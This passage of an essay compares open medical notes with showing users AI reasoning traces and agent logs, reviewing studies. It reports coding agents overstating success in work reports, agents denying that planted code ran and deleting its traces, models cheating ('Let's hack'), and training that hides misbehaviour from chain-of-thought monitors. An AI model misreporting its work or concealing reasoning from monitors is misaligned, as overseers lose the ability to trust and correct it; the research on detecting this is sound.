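Someone who asks an AI a question they can't answer themselves is in an even weaker position, because they have nothing to compare the answer with and can judge it only by whether the reasoning sounds right.

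### Judging an answer by its reasoning

Palod and colleagues tested people in that position. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry from a very hard engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

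The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups saw the answer with the raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Other software wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards.

The paper gives each group's recall (the share of right answers that people accepted) and precision (the share of accepted answers that were right). Because half the answers were wrong, these are enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted:

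wrong answers accepted per 100 = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The group that saw only the answer had 60.9 percent recall and 53.3 percent precision, which works out to about 53 false positives for every 100 actual positives (60.9 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533).

| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted, per 100 right answers | Accepted, per 100 wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
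| Answer alone | 61 | 53 | 53.8% |
| Answer and raw trace | 76 | 55 | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75 | 58 | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures don't fit this very well. With the trace, people accepted 15 more right answers per 100 and only two more wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened from 8 to 21 points, as much as it did with arguments for and against. Another table, with slightly different figures, shows no rise in acceptance of wrong answers, which was 54.2 percent with the answer alone and 54.0 percent with the trace.

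The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share fell from 47.3 percent with the answer alone to 41.9 percent with the trace, although the paper says that traces increased it.

The significance tests don't show whether the trace was "informative", because that requires comparing the trace group with the answer-only group. The tests instead compared every group with the one that saw arguments for and against. The trace group did about as well as that group overall (p = 0.93), while the answer-only group did worse (p = 0.03). The 95 percent confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, at 54 to 67 percent for the trace group and 46 to 60 percent for the answer-only group, so this study is too small to support a firm claim in either direction.

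Palod and colleagues have a point about mistakes, though. Nearly all of the apparent gain from the trace came from people accepting more right answers, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. If an AI were right 900 times in 1,000 and people behaved as they did in this study, the trace would lead them to accept about 135 more right answers and two more wrong ones. That could be well worth having, but it wouldn't help anyone catch mistakes. People accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers only when shown arguments for and against, and even that difference from seeing the answer alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

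In the same study, when people said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. A confusing trace seems to work as a warning, because most of the answers that came with one were wrong. With summaries, people judged 57 percent correctly when they said the summary had helped and 58 percent when they said it hadn't, so summarizing the trace may remove the warning.

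People who said they already knew how to solve a problem did better with the answer alone (80 percent correct) than with the trace (64 percent). This group was probably small, since the researchers chose problems they expected to be too hard for most participants, but the result fits the idea that a reader's existing knowledge matters more than the AI's reasoning.

### Finding an error in the reasoning

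In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in the AI's reasoning itself and asked 50 participants recruited from university classes to find them. Some traces contained a wrong calculation or a false premise, and others were sound. The study compared six ways of laying out the reasoning.

Readers caught mistakes best with plain step-by-step reasoning. They picked out the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of sound traces. For a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1 and 19.2 percent. Lim and colleagues stress that people preferred the format with the plan, but the vote was 13 to 11, too close to show a clear preference. Another question gives better evidence that readers' opinions of the formats didn't match their performance. Asked which format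 best supported critical evaluation, 16 people chose one that breaks a problem into smaller questions, and only six chose plain steps. Readers of the smaller-questions format found 90.5 percent of the planted errors but raised false alarms on 20.8 percent of sound traces, the highest rate of any format.

The success rate for plain steps is encouraging, but these traces were easy to read. They averaged about four steps, whereas a raw trace can run to pages. The planted errors were also visible in the text, unlike many errors.

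Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) included errors of omission in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and the reasoning behind the verdict. They had altered some of the reasoning so that it contradicted itself, included an invented detail, or skipped a necessary step. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of the examples with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail and only 39 percent of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound examples, so they probably detected fewer of the omissions than the 39 percent suggests.

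People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people whose example had no error. Readers spotted 40 percent of errors when the text used confident words like "clearly" and "definitely", compared with 50 percent when it used hedging words like "might" and "perhaps".

When Park and colleagues had a model grade unaltered reasoning from six systems, omissions were by far the most common fault. That reasoning was about moral verdicts rather than bookings, and people can disagree about whether a step is missing or just too obvious to write down. Joan's reasoning summary is also misleading because of an omission, since it leaves out that the agent guessed the cause of the cancellation.

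Some studies report benefits, mostly from better presentation. Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that 125 participants detected 73.5 percent of errors in ordinary step-by-step text and between 80.6 and 85.6 percent in three interactive versions. Felder (2025), in *ReTrace*, found that people understood traces more accurately and with less effort as diagrams than as raw text. These results show that layout matters, but neither study compares showing a trace with showing none. Raw traces seem to be particularly hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers found DeepSeek R1's raw traces more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations of them.

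### Checking what the agent did

Joan can use her action log without judging any reasoning, because she can compare each entry with something she already knows or can look up.

| Entry in the log | What Joan can compare it with | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Booked a flight for €212, arriving 11:20 | Her request: by noon, for no more than €250 | The booking meets both limits |
| Found a direct flight for €198, arriving 10:50 | The flight the agent booked | She paid €14 more for a stop and a later arrival |
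| Found one email about the cancellation | Her inbox | The email gives no cause |
| Claimed €176, cause "technical fault" | Her receipt and the same email | The amount can be checked, but the cause has no source |

This is similar to a patient noticing that their notes describe the wrong foot. A plausible explanation can't change what Joan finds. She might still want to know why the agent chose the more expensive flight, but she already has enough evidence to complain.

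Knowing what they asked for helps users catch an agent's mistakes only if they also see what it did. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a small study of people designing and using shopping agents, one participant reached the checkout expecting one item in the cart and was surprised to see four. Another had not switched on previews of the agent's actions and didn't realise that it had added four croissants.

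*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried an agent that displays its steps with text descriptions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The users were probably more familiar with such systems than Joan is, and they could see the agent's steps, but they didn't know the youth price.

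Another user in the study ordered a pizza with two extras. According to the display, the cart contained three items, and the user believed this, although it contained only two. Text describing an agent's actions is different from a record that software makes of each call and its result. In either case, the way to catch the error was to look at the cart, and a log is most useful when readers can check it against something outside the log.

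Omissions are a problem in logs too. Joan's agent searched her email for the word "cancelled" and found one message. If the airline had also sent an email headed "Changes to your trip", offering a free seat on another flight, the agent would have missed it, even though every line of the log would still be true. Joan might catch this if she remembered the second email. Otherwise, she would have to think about what the search could have missed, which is much harder than comparing two prices.

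### Logs that exposed a false report

The best documented cases come from programming, where an agent usually ends a job by writing a report of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and their agents. In one, an agent created four files describing jobs still to do, and reported that the number of pending jobs had gone from 6 to 14. The user already knew enough to doubt this and asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" A listing of the folder confirmed the mistake by showing only ten files, the original six and the four new ones.

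In another case, the agent was meant to add its changes to a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. It ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the work and reported "Done", but the user could see that the pull request still had conflicts. After some searching, the agent found that it had sent the changes to the main repository instead of the contributor's separate copy that the pull request drew from.

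Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). The developers had chosen to share their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

They also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 percent of these misdescribed an action, a quantity or the result of a check, which are the errors a log can most directly expose. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. To catch that, a reader has to try out the result or know what a finished job looks like. Joan knows this for a flight to Vienna, but someone who asks an agent to build a website may not.

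*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents falsely denied that planted code had run. The code was in a file with the same name as a legitimate piece of software, so a program could load it by mistake. Most of the agents that ran the code never mentioned the security problem in their final reports. Thirteen reports did mention it, but in three of them the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. In one trial the agent had also deleted a file the code left behind, so anyone who looked only at the final state of the folder would have missed the evidence.

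That is a strong argument for a log that the agent can't edit. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users can catch mistakes, because the researchers who read these logs had planted the code and knew what to look for.

### Long records and reading aids

Joan's log has four entries, but in Yang's cases the agent made an average of 35 tool calls just to sort out a disputed report, on top of the original work. Few people will read records of that length from start to finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on agents that browse the web, warns that a complete record of actions and reasoning can overwhelm ordinary users. It adds that a user who follows a link from the record may land on the page without the filters and sorting the agent had applied, and so can't easily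 see what the agent saw.

Medical notes raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Explainable Notes*, Kambhamettu, Metaxa and colleagues (2024) watched 15 patients read one of their own recent notes and asked them to point out what was useful and what was hard to understand. Two thirds had rated their understanding of their notes 4 or 5 out of 5 beforehand, but nearly all of them then pointed out passages that gave them trouble. Most of the patients sat on a hospital advisory council, so they were probably more confident readers than average. They wanted help finding the important parts of cluttered notes, understanding medical terms, and seeing how the clinician had arrived at an assessment.

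Readers of an AI record have much the same needs. A log of several hundred entries has far more clutter than a clinical note, though names like "submit_claim" are at least easier to guess than most medical abbreviations. The need to follow the AI's reasoning is harder to meet, because a trace may appear to explain a decision without containing the real reason for it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an aid for reading an agent's record and tested it on 12 new participants. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, marking each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. Each item linked to the relevant step or screenshot. People who spotted a wrong result took about 230 seconds with the aid, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 percent compared with 73. Worryingly, people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with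 the aid, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that the green check marks were partly to blame.

The list of assumptions seems the most promising part. In an earlier round, participants praised it and two used it to find errors. For Joan, a line reading "Assumed: the cancellation was due to a technical fault" would be more useful than the whole trace. But someone or something has to write that line. The researchers wrote their lists by hand from the agent's own account, and if that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, they marked it as met too.

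### Asking another AI to read it

Another AI is the obvious candidate to produce such a list. Patients already use chatbots to make sense of their notes, and in May 2026 OpenNotes published a guide in English and Spanish on how to do this. The guide covers possible uses, privacy and bias, and includes a reminder that the tools are no substitute for medical advice. OpenNotes also cites a small study of its own in which language models showed promise at interpreting notes.

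Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports that AI agents had written, along with the logs of their work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60 percent of those that human annotators had identified, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. When the researchers had it work through the kinds of error they had catalogued, it found 87 percent, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. A typical user would probably ask the simpler question and get the poorer result. The test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle from the logs, so it shows little about how a model would do where the logs have gaps.

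Models are less dependable at checking reasoning, and they have trouble with the same errors that people do. In Park's study, six models caught between 30 and 68 percent of the omissions. More specific instructions could raise the rate to 90 percent, but then the checker also wrongly flagged half of the sound examples.

An AI reader's clear advantage is that it can go through every entry in a long log and compare each one with Joan's request and her inbox. If it shows Joan the claim form and the airline's email and points out that only one mentions a technical fault, she can check this herself in a minute, so it hardly matters how the AI found it. If it only reports that everything looks fine, she has another summary to take on trust. It also won't account for her dislike of changing planes unless she mentions it.

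Who supplies the AI reader matters a good deal. If the travel company supplied it, the company could give it the same instruction not to mention partner airlines. An assistant that Joan chose herself would have no such instruction, but it would need the actual log. So there is a case for giving users their logs even if hardly anyone reads them, because users could pass them to an assistant of their choice, much as patients can take a note they don't understand to another doctor.

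## How being read changes what is written

Williams, the surgeon in *Breen*, said he might have written his notes differently for a patient to read. If many clinicians do that, open notes have a drawback that surveys of patients can't detect, because patients won't know that a suspicion was left out. The fifth premise of the argument for open AI records is that having readers doesn't spoil the record. This is only partly true of clinical notes, and whether it is true of an AI's reasoning trace depends mostly on how the company trains the model.

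### What clinicians say they leave out

*Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a 2025 review by Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 42 studies, more than half of them American, and excludes studies that only asked clinicians what they expected to happen. Among clinicians whose patients could already read their records online, between 15 and 52 percent, depending on the study, said they had become less candid.

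Much of what clinicians left out was uncertain. They avoided listing tentative diagnoses, especially of serious illnesses, and some kept back hunches and worries that could have helped the next clinician. Many didn't want to frighten or confuse patients before talking to them, while others worried about their reputation or legal trouble. Two studies found clinicians keeping "shadow records", private notes outside the official file. These notes record the clinicians' doubts, but the next doctor may never see them.

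Some omissions protect the patient. A violent partner who gets into a patient's account could learn that the patient has reported the violence, so clinicians often describe abuse vaguely or leave it out. Sweden's portal hides entries with certain tags, such as "risk for domestic violence". The figures for lost candour count these clinicians together with those who leave out a suspected cancer.

Two studies found that significantly more clinicians expected to become less honest than later said they had. Doctors in the American pilot also expected more trouble than they got. In another study, clinicians changed their wording most just after patients got access, then gradually returned to their old habits. But clinicians may not like to admit that they keep incomplete records, and in some studies they could choose which notes to share, so they may have held back the most sensitive ones.

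Some notes also improved because clinicians knew patients could read them. Clinicians in 15 studies said they had changed their tone or wording, for example by dropping labels like "difficult" and "noncompliant". In a Dutch study, 40 percent said they had switched to plainer language. A few wrote in more detail because they expected patients to complain about anything missing. More respectful wording can also give the next doctor more information, as when "stopped the tablets because they made her sick" replaces "noncompliant".

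### What the notes themselves show

Only eight of the 42 studies examined actual notes, in samples of between 200 and 164,806. The results were mixed.

| What researchers measured | What they found after patients got access |
|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Harder in two studies, easier in one |
| Length | Longer progress notes in two studies, a long-term decline in a third |
| Emotional tone | No change in one study |
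| Mentions of mental health | More in pulmonology, fewer in rheumatology |
| Choice of words | In one study, less use of "distress" and "concerning for", more of "improving" |

The last row comes closest to measuring candour. Doctors use "concerning for" to introduce a suspicion, as in "concerning for lymphoma", so the phrase's decline fits what clinicians reported about tentative diagnoses. But they may have expressed the same suspicions in other words. To tell whether they left any out, a researcher would need to know what they were thinking, which word counts don't show.

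The best evidence about candour is still clinicians' own reports. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues warn that omissions could endanger patients and mislead other clinicians. This is plausible, but these studies did not measure it.

### Writing for an audience

Two philosophers have argued that openness can make people less honest. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argues that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Openness removes secrecy, but people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Employers, for example, may write bland, uninformative references.

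C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, takes the argument further. Experts often act for reasons that outsiders can't assess. A skilled pediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill, but may struggle to explain how. If experts have to justify themselves to the public, they come under pressure to offer reasons the public can follow, and this can affect them in three ways:

- Deception: they act as before but invent presentable reasons.
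- Limitation: they act only where they can find a presentable reason.
- Guidance: they start choosing whatever is easiest to justify.

One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American theatre. Members of Congress criticised it because the plays it supported sold few tickets. Under limitation, the Endowment would rule out plays that were sure to lose money and choose the best of the rest. Under guidance, it would pick the plays likely to sell the most tickets. It couldn't use deception, because the box office figures were public.

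The medical evidence is mostly about the mildest of these effects, where the record changes but the treatment doesn't. For example, a doctor who suspects cancer may order a scan but leave the suspicion out of the note. The review is about documentation, so it can't show how often doctors avoid ordering a scan because it would be awkward to explain.

Patients also differ from the audience Nguyen has in mind because they know a lot about their own case and can ask the author what a note means. O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can check specific information and go back to its source, and open notes let patients do both. Doctors also already wrote notes with insurers and lawyers in mind, so the notes were never private thoughts. Some clinicians in the review said they had always written openly and saw no need to change.

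Neither reply solves the problem of tentative diagnoses, which other clinicians need but patients may dread. Meier-Diedrich and colleagues doubt that a single note can serve all its readers.

### How a trace changes

A doctor may tone down a note because the patient could read it that evening. Being read doesn't affect an AI model in this way, because the model has finished writing the trace by the time a user opens it, and the user's reading doesn't change the model that will write the next one.

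If the company tells a model in advance that users will see its reasoning, the model might write differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) treat the effect of such knowledge as an open question in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports a finding that is reassuring for now.

Training is the larger concern. Developers have a model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the final answer, not the trace. Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, explain that a trace can therefore contain things that would lower the score if they appeared in the answer. For instance, models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in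 their traces. Doctors need some courage to be candid in their notes, whereas models are candid mostly because their traces are not graded.

That can change in several ways, and only some of them involve users.

**Grading the trace.** A developer can score the trace directly, for example to make it shorter or to remove offensive remarks. In 2025 OpenAI researchers, including Bowen Baker, reported that if a developer penalises bad thoughts found by a monitor that reads the traces, the model may keep misbehaving but produce traces in which the monitor can no longer detect it.

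The clearest way that giving users access could spoil the trace is through their ratings. Suppose Joan reads in the trace that she "probably doesn't read her mail closely" and gives the booking one star. Companies can use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and then use it to score new attempts. Korbak and colleagues point out that people's reactions to traces could influence training in this way even if the reward model only ever sees answers.

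**Spillover from answers.** Training can also change the trace when both the graders and the users see only the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, identifies two causes. One is that the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so if it learns to make its answers look safe, it may do the same with its traces.

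The other cause is that the agent's answer depends on its trace. Suppose an agent makes 100 practice bookings and admits to guessing in 50 of its traces. It repeats the admission to the customer in 30 of those 50 cases, and admits to guessing in only 5 of the other 50 messages. A grader who sees only the messages gives a point to each one that sounds certain. Bookings with an admission in the trace then average 0.4 points, and the rest average 0.9. Training therefore makes admissions in the traces less common, even though nobody has looked at the traces.

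The evidence for spillover is still fairly thin. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that an earlier note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), tested only one task, on which the model could probably cheat with little or no reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the researchers' own summary of the later work, reports that two remedies made traces easier to monitor without hurting performance in two of three settings.

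Training can't easily remove the written steps that a model needs for hard problems, like those in METR's tests. Korbak and colleagues contrast these steps with reasoning that a model tends to write but doesn't need. Joan's agent could have entered "technical fault" on the form without writing anything first, so training could remove its admission without hurting performance.

### OpenAI's reason for hiding traces

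When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces from users and showed them a summary instead. Its reasons were partly commercial and partly about safety. It wanted to be able to monitor the traces for signs of misbehaviour, which meant leaving them as the model wrote them. It therefore didn't want to train the model to make its traces follow content policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users traces produced without that training.

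This is much like a shadow record, with one text for the customer and a franker one for the professionals. Reviewers of open notes see shadow records as a sign that something has gone wrong, partly because these records can keep information from colleagues. OpenAI's version at least lets the company's monitors see the franker text. If a separate model writes the summary, the company can also make it as polite as it likes without changing the trace, but then Joan gets the text most exposed to commercial pressure.

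If training a trace to look good makes it less useful for monitoring, companies have a strong reason not to do it. But a company can avoid such training and still show the trace to users. To justify hiding traces, OpenAI also needs to assume that a company whose customers can read them will eventually train them to look good.

Korbak and colleagues, who include several OpenAI researchers, consider that a serious risk. They write that showing traces to users would let them notice and report problems, but could also create heavy pressure to make the traces "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They don't recommend for or against showing them.

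### What happened to the hidden traces

A developer can accidentally grade its model's traces, even without pressure from users. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that a technical error had exposed traces to the scoring system in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, much smaller error in training Opus 4.6. A reader's comment under that post quotes a statement that the larger error was confined to a few kinds of task, including office work and operating a computer's graphical interface. Those are fairly close to what Joan's agent does.

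In the same post, Redwood, an AI safety organisation, praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that some of its graders had also seen traces. Even Redwood's researchers, who follow this subject closely, had no way of knowing this before the disclosure.

OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure with Redwood, which published an assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of training attempts. OpenAI had found the problem by building a system to detect this kind of grading and running it on past training. It concluded that the training probably hadn't done much harm, for two main reasons:

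- Seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the scores that the graders gave.
- OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can use a model's traces stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure.

Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is that training could suppress rare but important admissions. Suppose the model revealed a bad goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. They would make up 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall (the review has 1.5 per 10,000, apparently a slip). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while OpenAI's measures stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed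 admissions of this general kind at about 3 percent.

To rule this out, an outsider would need to know how much training the model had received in total. OpenAI knows the figure but treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood's reviewer found OpenAI's analysis reasonable if readers gave the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed it had chosen its evidence to reassure them.

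Redwood also thinks the accidents may matter less than other influences. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because training on answers also affects the traces. Developers sometimes train new models on text from old ones, so a new model could learn to write tidied-up traces. Unlike the clinicians in one study, who went back to their old way of writing, a model has no earlier habit to return to.

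If Redwood is right about spillover, hiding traces from users removes the influence of their ratings and some of the commercial pressure, but the graders' mistakes and the spillover remain.

### A promise not to train on traces

A company could show users the traces and commit not to train on them. Besides ruling out direct grading of the traces, it would have to exclude from training any ratings from users who had read the trace, or ask for a rating before letting them open it. Joan's opinion of this trace might still affect how she rates her next booking, but much less than it would affect a rating she gives just after reading it.

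The company would also have to avoid choosing between model versions based on how presentable their traces are. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar risk when developers repeatedly use what they find in traces to fix their training tasks. No single training run rewards a tidier trace, but over several runs developers may keep the models whose traces raise the fewest concerns.

Commercial pressure would make the promise hard to keep. A screenshot of one rude sentence about a customer could spread widely, and a trace in which the agent admitted favouring partner airlines could end up in a lawsuit. The company could redact lines before display and keep the original intact for monitoring, but users would then lose unfiltered access. If it showed users the original, the text that monitors rely on would remain under full commercial pressure.

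Outsiders could check part of the promise by inspecting what the graders receive. Redwood Research estimates that examining 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error. If a share *p* of training attempts is affected, the chance that *n* random samples include no affected attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples miss the problem |
|---|---|
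| 8 percent, as with Claude Mythos Preview | 0.02 percent |
| 1.5 percent, as with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22 percent |
| 0.01 percent, the upper limit for the smaller error with Opus 4.6 | 99 percent |

An auditor would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding the smallest of these errors. Redwood suggests a test that software could run at that scale. The software would change the trace, leave the rest of the attempt alone and score it again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the grader is responding to the trace.

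Only someone with access to the company's training systems could do this, so users would have to rely on auditors. O'Neill would probably approve, since she wants institutions to answer to people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. Nguyen would add that the public then has to decide whether to trust the auditors. That seems acceptable here, because Joan could not learn what the graders saw from reading traces, however many she read.

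An audit of the graders wouldn't detect spillover, so someone would also have to examine the traces themselves. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish regular measurements of how easily their models can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to start, which is to have another language model rate each trace's legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). If traces were public, outside researchers could do this for each new model and notice if the ratings fell. High ratings wouldn't prove much about Joan's case, though, because a trace can be clear and seem complete without mentioning the partner airlines.

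So OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to train on traces but a weaker reason to hide them. How much weaker depends on whether a company would keep its promise not to train on them once customers started complaining, which nobody can tell from the technical evidence. Without an audit, such a promise gives little assurance, since two leading developers discovered in 2026 that they had been grading traces by mistake.

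### Whether action logs have the same problem

Training affects logs and reasoning traces differently. Training a model to write nicer traces can change how the traces describe a decision without changing the decision. Developers are supposed to train agents on what they do, and if that training changes an agent's behaviour, an accurate log records the new behaviour. The agent can't make a €212 booking look better in the log by describing it differently, because ordinary software writes that entry.

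In Nguyen's terms, the log is like the theatre's box office figures. It leaves little room for deception, so any pressure from readers is on the agent's actions. Users often want that. If Joan can see a €198 direct flight in the log next to the more expensive one her agent booked, the company has a reason to build an agent that books the cheaper flight.

Users' reactions to logs could guide an agent toward worse work. If users reward logs that look thorough, an agent may learn to run a dozen searches where two would do. If they complain whenever a cheaper fare appears, it may learn to always book the cheapest flight, even one with a 25-minute connection that a good human travel agent would avoid. O'Neill describes the same problem among professionals, whose need to protect themselves from complaints leads to "defensive medicine, defensive teaching and defensive policing".

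A company that dislikes what its logs reveal could also change what goes into them, for example by giving the agent a search tool that lists only partner airlines. The log would still be accurate, but it wouldn't include the €198 fare. Joan could find that fare only if she searched for flights herself before the price changed.

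## What is withheld from patients and from AI users, and why

The sixth premise is that no reason for withholding AI records outweighs the case for access. The premise would be too strong if it allowed no exceptions, since patients don't see everything either. The important distinction is between reasons that justify leaving out particular passages and reasons that justify refusing the whole record.

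"Unfiltered" also means something different in each field. Patients read the note as the doctor wrote it, but they don't see the thinking the doctor left out. An unfiltered reasoning trace would give users more than patients get, while an unfiltered action log is closer to what patients already have.

### The exceptions to patients' access

American providers can refuse patients access to their records on only a few grounds, according to guidance from the federal health department (HHS), *Under what circumstances may a covered entity deny an individual’s request*. One ground covers psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes to record or analyse what a patient said in a session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. Diagnoses, medicines and treatment plans don't count, so a therapist can't withhold them by putting them in those notes.

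This is probably the closest medical counterpart to a hidden trace, but it wouldn't justify hiding everything in Joan's trace. The remark about her mail habits is a bit like a therapist's private observation, but the guess about the cause of the cancellation is more like part of the treatment, because the agent put it on a form in her name.

A provider can also refuse if a health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. HHS gives the example of a suicidal patient and expects such refusals to be extremely rare. A provider can't refuse just because harm is possible, or out of concern that the patient will misunderstand the record or find it upsetting.

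Other grounds protect third parties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), providers may withhold information that would probably reveal a confidential source, such as a daughter who privately told the doctor about her father's drinking. They may also withhold a passage about another person if releasing it would probably cause that person substantial harm. This second ground dates back at least to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

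A provider that refuses a patient access to part of a record has to explain why in writing, in plain language, and must still release the rest. If the provider refuses on grounds of danger, the patient can ask for a review by a professional who took no part in the original decision. Patients don't have to give a reason for their request, and a provider can't refuse because it dislikes a reason they do give.

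### Test results that arrive before the doctor calls

Before the 2021 federal rule, many American hospitals held back results such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that might show cancer, so that a doctor could talk to the patient first. Most now release results immediately. Such results can be far more frightening than an ordinary note, so they are a hard test of the case for openness.

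*Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 8,139 people at four American medical centres. Of those who answered the question, 95.7 percent wanted results as soon as they were available, even if their clinician hadn't seen them yet. Among people whose results weren't normal, the figure was 95.3 percent.

Overall, 7.5 percent were more worried after looking. The share was 16.5 percent for results that weren't normal and 5.0 percent for normal ones. (These last two figures may count some people more than once, since the normal group has 5,918 answers and only 3,582 respondents reported normal results.)

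Only 19 percent of the people invited to the survey took part, and all of them had already chosen to look at results online. The survey had no comparison group of people who heard their results from a doctor first. People who learn about a tumour by phone worry too, so some of the extra worry probably came from the news rather than the portal.

Later evidence is somewhat more reassuring. Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, surveyed 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and used hospital records to confirm that they had opened their results. Only 4.6 percent became more anxious after looking, whereas 28 percent said they had been at least somewhat anxious while waiting. Abnormal results were not clearly linked to increased anxiety, but patients whose tests could diagnose cancer had about one and a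 half times the odds of becoming more anxious. Of the patients who became more anxious, 79.5 percent still planned to look immediately next time.

Understanding test results is a bigger problem for patients than worrying about them. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) estimates from a 2024 national survey that 58 percent of American adults with recent results saw them before hearing from their provider. Of those, 66 percent said they understood the results well or very well. Only 28 percent of patients with results recalled getting a choice about whether to see them first.

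Some states have brought back delays in releasing certain test results. A Texas law, *relating to the disclosure of certain medical information by electronic means*, took effect in September 2025. It forbids releasing a result electronically before the third day after it is final if it may reveal a genetic marker or is a scan or pathology report reasonably likely to show cancer. According to Reed Smith's *Texas Senate Bill No. 922*, the aim is to give doctors time to offer context and support. The law firm says Kentucky and California also permit delays, and the College of American Pathologists' *Texas Mandates EHR Delays for Release of Sensitive Test Results* lists Montana and Tennessee too.

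The American Medical Association has drafted a model law for other states. Its article *States move to give patients more control over test results* defends "rare, brief pauses" that let doctors deliver bad news and respect what patients prefer. The Texas law serves the first aim better than the second, because it makes no exception for patients who would rather not wait. According to the survey evidence, most patients would rather not.

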